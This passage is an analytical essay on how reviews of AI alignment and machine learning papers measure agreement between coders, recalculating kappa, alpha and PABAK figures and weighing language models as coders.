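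$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of papers that the first and second coders assigned code *k*. A negative kappa means that the coders agreed less often than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the coders' answers were shuffled together. Alpha works with any number of coders, even when some answers are missing. For two coders answering one yes-or-no question about many papers, it is usually close to kappa.

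PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that every code is equally likely. With two codes, chance agreement is then 50%, and the formula becomes $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement. With *k* codes, it is $(k\,p_o - 1)/(k - 1)$. PABAK is therefore percent agreement on a different scale.

These measures can give very different results for the same coders. Suppose two people read 100 papers and record whether each one defines "values". In the first case below, nearly all the papers lack a definition, and in the second, half do.

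| | Definitions are rare | Half the papers have one |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "no definition" | 82 | 42 |
| Both say "definition" | 2 | 42 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement (each coder says "no" equally often) | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The low kappa in the first case reflects real disagreement. The two coders agreed on only two of the 18 papers in which at least one of them saw a definition, so they are bad at telling which papers contain one. They can still be right that most papers lack a definition. Whether 84% agreement is good enough depends on whether a reader wants to know about particular papers or only about the total.

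For kappa, many researchers use the labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff is stricter about alpha, and recommends relying on data only at 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The cutoffs on both scales are conventions and don't mark abrupt changes in reliability.

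### An average of 85% or 70%

Smart and colleagues, who scored the theory of value in 94 influential papers, write that agreement "averages overall around 85%". The fifteen agreement rates in their table average 69.9%, and only three are above 85%. The six highest average 84%, so the published figure may cover only the questions with the highest agreement. It may also come from a different stage of the work, since the annotators discussed many of their disagreements after a first pass.

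These are the rates for eight of the questions:

| Question | Agreement | Mean kappa | Alpha | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are values measurable? | 88.8% | 0.541 | 0.269 | 0.775 |
| Which humans' values? | 86.8% | 0.299 | 0.000 | 0.736 |
| Preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.467 | 0.373 | 0.710 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 84.2% | 0.365 | 0.428 | 0.685 |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% | 0.221 | 0.247 | 0.501 |
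| Monism or pluralism? | 54.0% | 0.218 | 0.349 | 0.079 |
| Thin or thick account? | 52.8% | 0.239 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Static or dynamic values? | 51.0% | 0.133 | 0.204 | 0.021 |

The highest alpha in the full table is 0.428, for utility maximisation, which is well below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lowest is −0.015, for whether a paper holds that AI should follow human values, which means the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict.

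Coders agreed 86.8% of the time on "Which humans' values?", but alpha was exactly zero. High agreement can occur with an alpha of zero when almost all the answers are the same. Two coders who each wrote "none specified" on a random 93% of their forms would match about 87% of the time by chance.

The ranking of the questions also depends on the statistic. The annotators agreed much more on definitions than on monism and pluralism when measured by percent agreement, but less when measured by alpha. The kappas are averages over four pairs of annotators, while alpha pools everyone's answers, and the two can differ a lot. For the question on the size of the rater pool, mean kappa is 0.056 and alpha is 0.348.

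Smart and colleagues calculate PABAK as twice the agreement minus one, which is correct for questions with two possible answers. Their form allowed a third, "not applicable". For static or dynamic values, the two-answer formula gives 0.021, which is close to chance, while the three-answer formula gives 0.265. For definitions, the score rises from 0.501 to 0.627. The published PABAKs are too low for questions with three answers, though the corrected scores still don't account for how common each answer was.

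### What the disagreement does to the findings

The best-known result of the study is that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. The annotators agreed on this question for 75.1% of papers. If 79% of all their answers were "no", chance agreement would be

$$0.79^2 + 0.21^2 = 0.668$$

and kappa would be

$$\frac{0.751 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} \approx 0.25,$$

which is close to the reported alpha of 0.247. An agreement rate that sounds respectable is only eight percentage points better than chance.

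The same figures give a range for the finding. Suppose each paper had two annotators who answered only yes or no. They disagreed on 24.9% of papers, and each of those papers contributed one "no". Both annotators must then have answered "no" for 0.79 − 0.249/2, or about 67% of papers, and at least one did so for about 91%. In a sample of 94, the annotators would have agreed that roughly 63 papers had no definition and 8 had one, and split on the other 23.

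The main conclusion holds, because even on the strict count two thirds of these papers don't say what values are. But the annotators could not reliably identify the papers that do. When one annotator found a definition or description, the other agreed only about 41% of the time. These codes are therefore a poor way to select papers for a study of how alignment papers define values.

Vida and colleagues found that 66% of papers on morality in language research leave their terms undefined. The 13-point gap between their review and the review of 94 papers is smaller than the gap between a strict and a lenient count of those 94 papers (67% to 91%), so it is weak evidence that one field is more careless than the other.

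The result on thin and thick accounts of values is much less secure. The published shares are 66% thin and 3% thick, which leaves 31% for "not applicable". The annotators agreed 52.8% of the time, about the same as the 53% expected if they had assigned the three answers at random in those proportions. If nearly all their disagreements were between "thin" and "not applicable", both chose "thin" for about 42% of papers and at least one did for about 90%. The finding that thick accounts are rare is more secure, because if only 3% of answers were "thick", at most 6% of papers received that answer from either annotator.

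These reconstructions assume that the published percentages are shares of all annotators' answers, as the chart captions suggest. The assumption doesn't fit every question. For preferences and principles, it implies an alpha of about 0.53, but the table has 0.373. The table may weight the pairs of annotators equally even though they read different numbers of papers, or some percentages may be shares of papers rather than of answers. Each annotator's answers would show the reason for the mismatch, if they were published.

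### Why the other studies' figures are hard to compare

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, recorded what 100 highly cited machine learning papers treat as desirable in research, such as performance, efficiency or novelty. These are not alignment targets, but the coders faced a similar difficulty, because authors often imply a value without naming it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, scored eight alignment papers, including the InstructGPT paper, on research standards such as transparency and independent verification. With the reviews from earlier sections, the results look like this:

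| Study | What the coders had to decide | Papers coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart and colleagues | What theory of value a paper implies | 94 | 70% on average; alpha up to 0.428 |
| Birhane and colleagues | Which of 75 values a paper promotes | 40 | 87.0%; kappa 0.45 |
| Vida and colleagues | 14 questions on relevance, theory and aims | 25 | Alpha 0.707 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Whether to include a paper | 70 | 82% |
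| Shen and colleagues | Which parts of a framework a paper studies | 411 | 78% |
| Navaie | How well a paper meets eight standards | 3 | 83%; weighted kappa 0.79 |
| McKinlay and colleagues | Which themes a passage belongs to | None | None |

The agreement figures in the last column of this table do not rank the studies by quality. Kirk and colleagues, for example, measured agreement only on which papers to include in their review. They then refined the inclusion criteria, so the 82% applies to an earlier version. They report no agreement figure for the codes behind their findings, such as how a paper defines preferences. Their first search kept 57 of 175 papers. If the inclusion rate was similar among the 70 papers screened by more than one coder, chance agreement was about 56% and kappa about 0.59.

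Shen and colleagues report in a footnote a "joint probability of agreement" (percent agreement) of 0.78 for the final round, in which they marked the parts of their framework that each paper investigated. A reader can't correct this figure for chance without knowing how often they marked each part. If they left half the parts unmarked, 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.56, and if they left 80% unmarked, to a kappa of 0.31.

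Birhane and colleagues report 87.0% agreement, but much of that probably also comes from values that both coders left unmarked, since there were 75 to look for. Their kappa for values per paper was 0.45, using a version of the statistic that allows several codes per paper. Agreement was higher when coders sorted papers into four ordered categories, with a kappa of 0.60 for how far a paper justified its social benefits and 0.79 for how far it discussed possible harms. However, 98 of the 100 papers did not mention harms at all.

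Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, gives a kappa of 0.61 for the same task, again with 40% of the papers coded twice. By Landis and Koch's labels, the result fell from "substantial" to "moderate" between the thesis and the published paper, although the two versions used different kinds of kappa. The findings changed as well:

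| Value | Papers promoting it, thesis | Papers promoting it, published version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalisation | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |

Every share rose by 9 to 14 percentage points. Merged categories may partly explain the rise, since the thesis lists 67 values and the published version lists 59. Yet the same six values top both lists in almost the same order. Birhane and colleagues also found that their annotators largely agreed on how to rank the values by frequency. A statement such as "performance is more common than novelty" is therefore much safer than "77% of papers promote novelty".

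Vida and colleagues report an alpha of 0.707 for agreement between their own coding and that of two hired annotators. One annotator coded ten papers and the other coded fifteen different ones. This tests whether an outsider can reproduce the researchers' coding after an explanation of the terms, which is harder and more useful than testing agreement among co-authors. Vida and colleagues call the result "substantial", following Landis and Koch, but by Krippendorff's standard it supports only tentative conclusions.

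The alpha is also a single figure for 229 answers to 14 questions, which can make coders look more reliable than they are. Suppose 95% of papers get a "yes" on one question and 95% get a "no" on another. Coders who ignored the papers and answered at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time. Their kappa would be zero on each question, but 0.81 if the answers were pooled, because half of the pooled answers would be "yes" and chance agreement would appear to be 50%. Vida and colleagues' questions range from whether a paper is relevant, which most were bound to be, to whether it proposes a new way to measure morality. An alpha for each question would show how far their finding on definitions can be trusted.

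Percent agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. The annotators for *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate long AI-written texts, matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions, 69% of multiple-choice questions, and 53% on the remaining two questions. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.51, 0.52 and 0.46, so chance accounts for almost all of the fall in percent agreement. These figures come from five papers coded at the end of the annotators' training, after which each annotator coded between 50 and 138 papers.

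In Navaie's study, a second coder scored three of the eight papers on eight standards, and the two coders matched on 20 of the 24 scores. The true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 93% if the scores were independent, which is unlikely for scores from the same paper. The weighted kappa of 0.79 also treats a near miss as partial agreement, counting a one-point difference on the three-point scale a quarter as much as a two-point difference. Navaie acknowledges the small overlap and presents the result only as evidence that someone else can use the scoring guide. But the abstract attaches the 0.79 to the whole exercise and doesn't mention that it rests on three papers.

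### Whether agreement is the right test

McKinlay and colleagues used a single coder, which is normal in some kinds of qualitative research. Researchers who work this way treat a theme as an interpretation and judge it by how well it fits the texts and how much it explains. A second reader with different training may notice something else in the same passage without either reader being wrong.

Smart and colleagues make a similar argument below their table of agreement rates. They write that agreement statistics assume that coders are interchangeable, "which we are not". They do not claim that their survey is objective, and they suggest that low agreement may reflect the design of their questions or the subjectivity of the task. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of whether machine learning papers report where their human-labelled data comes from, also complains, more generally, that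 the usual procedure treats people as instruments that turn the world into structured data. In that study, several people read each paper and then discussed it as a group.

Another reason to be wary of chasing high agreement scores is that the easiest way to raise them is to ask coders a shallower question. Two coders who record whether the word "values" appears in an abstract will agree almost perfectly, but they will learn very little about what the paper proposes an AI system should do. Deciding whether a paper treats values as preferences requires judgement, so coders will disagree more.

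Birhane and colleagues defend their work by noting that they spent more than a year with the papers, recoded the early ones, looked for cases that contradicted their findings, described their own backgrounds, and published all their annotations. They concede that other researchers might label individual sentences differently, but expect them to reach similar conclusions about which values are most common. The two versions of their study rank the values similarly, which supports that expectation, though the same team produced both.

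Some of what these studies report can be checked by close reading and doesn't depend on coder agreement. For example, Smart and colleagues quote a paper that switches from "values" to "preferences" in one sentence, and readers can judge that from the quotation.

Smart and colleagues' figure of 82% of papers treating values as preferences is a claim about 94 papers, and people will repeat it without naming the annotators. It implies that another competent reader would get roughly the same number, so it can't be defended as just one team's interpretation. If the result depends on who is reading, the report should show that, for instance by giving a range from the strictest reading to the most generous. Smart and colleagues also describe their own agreement as high, so it is fair to check it. McKinlay and colleagues' six themes can likewise stand as an interpretation, but their claim that each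 theme's share of papers stayed steady over the years is a measurement made by one person.

Coders can also disagree about simple questions. Some of the questions in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* sound purely factual, such as whether a paper's labels came from human annotators. All the readers agreed on that for only 51.3% of papers in the first round, but for 82.9% in the second. Differences of perspective probably don't explain the early disagreement, since a second round removed most of it. More likely, machine learning papers are often unclear about such things and the readers had not yet settled how to treat unclear cases. The annotators of alignment papers may have had the same trouble, and low agreement alone can't show whether a question is deep or just badly worded.

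### When language models do the coding

A language model can read thousands of papers using the same instructions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one to score more than 3,500 papers, far more than any of the teams above could have read closely. Running a second model and seeing whether the two agree may seem like a good check on the first.

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 each tag 257 papers that criticise how researchers evaluate language technology. They gave both models worked examples and a codebook of 22 concerns that they had written. The models chose identical tags for 217 papers (84.4%), with a kappa of 0.835. The highest kappa for human coders in the table above is Navaie's 0.79, which comes from only three papers and gives credit for near misses.

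The agreement is partly due to human sorting. Before the models started, the researchers had sorted each paper into a broad area, such as data or metrics, and for most papers a model could choose only from the two to seven tags in that area. Kappa does not correct for this restriction. The published figures imply chance agreement of only about 5%, but two models choosing at random among seven data tags would match more often than that. The models also did worse on papers from general machine learning venues (69.2% identical) than on papers from the main archive of language research (89.6%).

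Even high agreement would not show that the tags were right, as Dhar and colleagues say. If two models each code 80% of papers correctly on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68% of papers. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every paper but are still wrong about one in five. Language models learn from much the same text, and in this study they followed the same codebook and examples, so they may well share mistakes. For example, both might code the InstructGPT paper's target as instructions because of its title.

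Human coders can share mistakes too. The annotators in the study by Smart and colleagues were all co-authors who had helped write the questions, and several of the questions came from a critique of preferentism. Agreement among the annotators would show that they applied the critique consistently, but not that the papers express the views it attributes to them. Tolmeijer and colleagues used a better check when they asked the builders of ethical machines whether the review had classified their systems correctly.

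Dhar and colleagues used a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to settle the 40 disagreements by checking the source papers. People then checked the tags on all 257 papers, including those on which the models had agreed, and looked for concerns that the models had missed. Checking the agreed cases is essential because they would contain any mistakes the models shared. The remaining weakness is that the reviewers started from the models' tags, and someone who sees a plausible tag first may be slow to reject it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh changed many of their own scores after reading a model's explanations.

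A stricter test compares a model with labels that people assigned without seeing its answers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, aimed to extend the work of Birhane and colleagues to 226,600 abstracts. Two of them labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values and agreed on a final label for each. The team then tested word lists and prompted language models on sentences they had set aside. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that falls if a method misses cases or raises false alarms. They beat the language models on at least five of the ten values.

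That comparison is out of date as a guide to language models, since the systems available by early 2025 were much weaker than today's. It is more interesting as evidence about word lists. Birhane and colleagues had found that keyword searches and simple classifiers favour values that are easy to spot and miss subtler ones. Both results can be right, because a word list can work for ten known values in single sentences, where "faster" usually signals efficiency, but can't be used to find values that aren't on it. A word list would also be a bad way to code alignment targets, because so many authors write "values" when they mean preferences.

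If people have checked a random sample of a model's labels, they can use its error rate to correct its totals. Suppose a model reports that 79% of papers lack a definition of values. The check shows that it catches 95% of the papers that lack one, but also wrongly flags 40% of the papers that have one. The true share is then

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} \approx 0.71.$$

With a correction like this, a review could cover thousands of papers while people read only a few hundred. But someone still has to decide which papers in the sample define values, and the annotators who did this by hand disagreed on a quarter of them.
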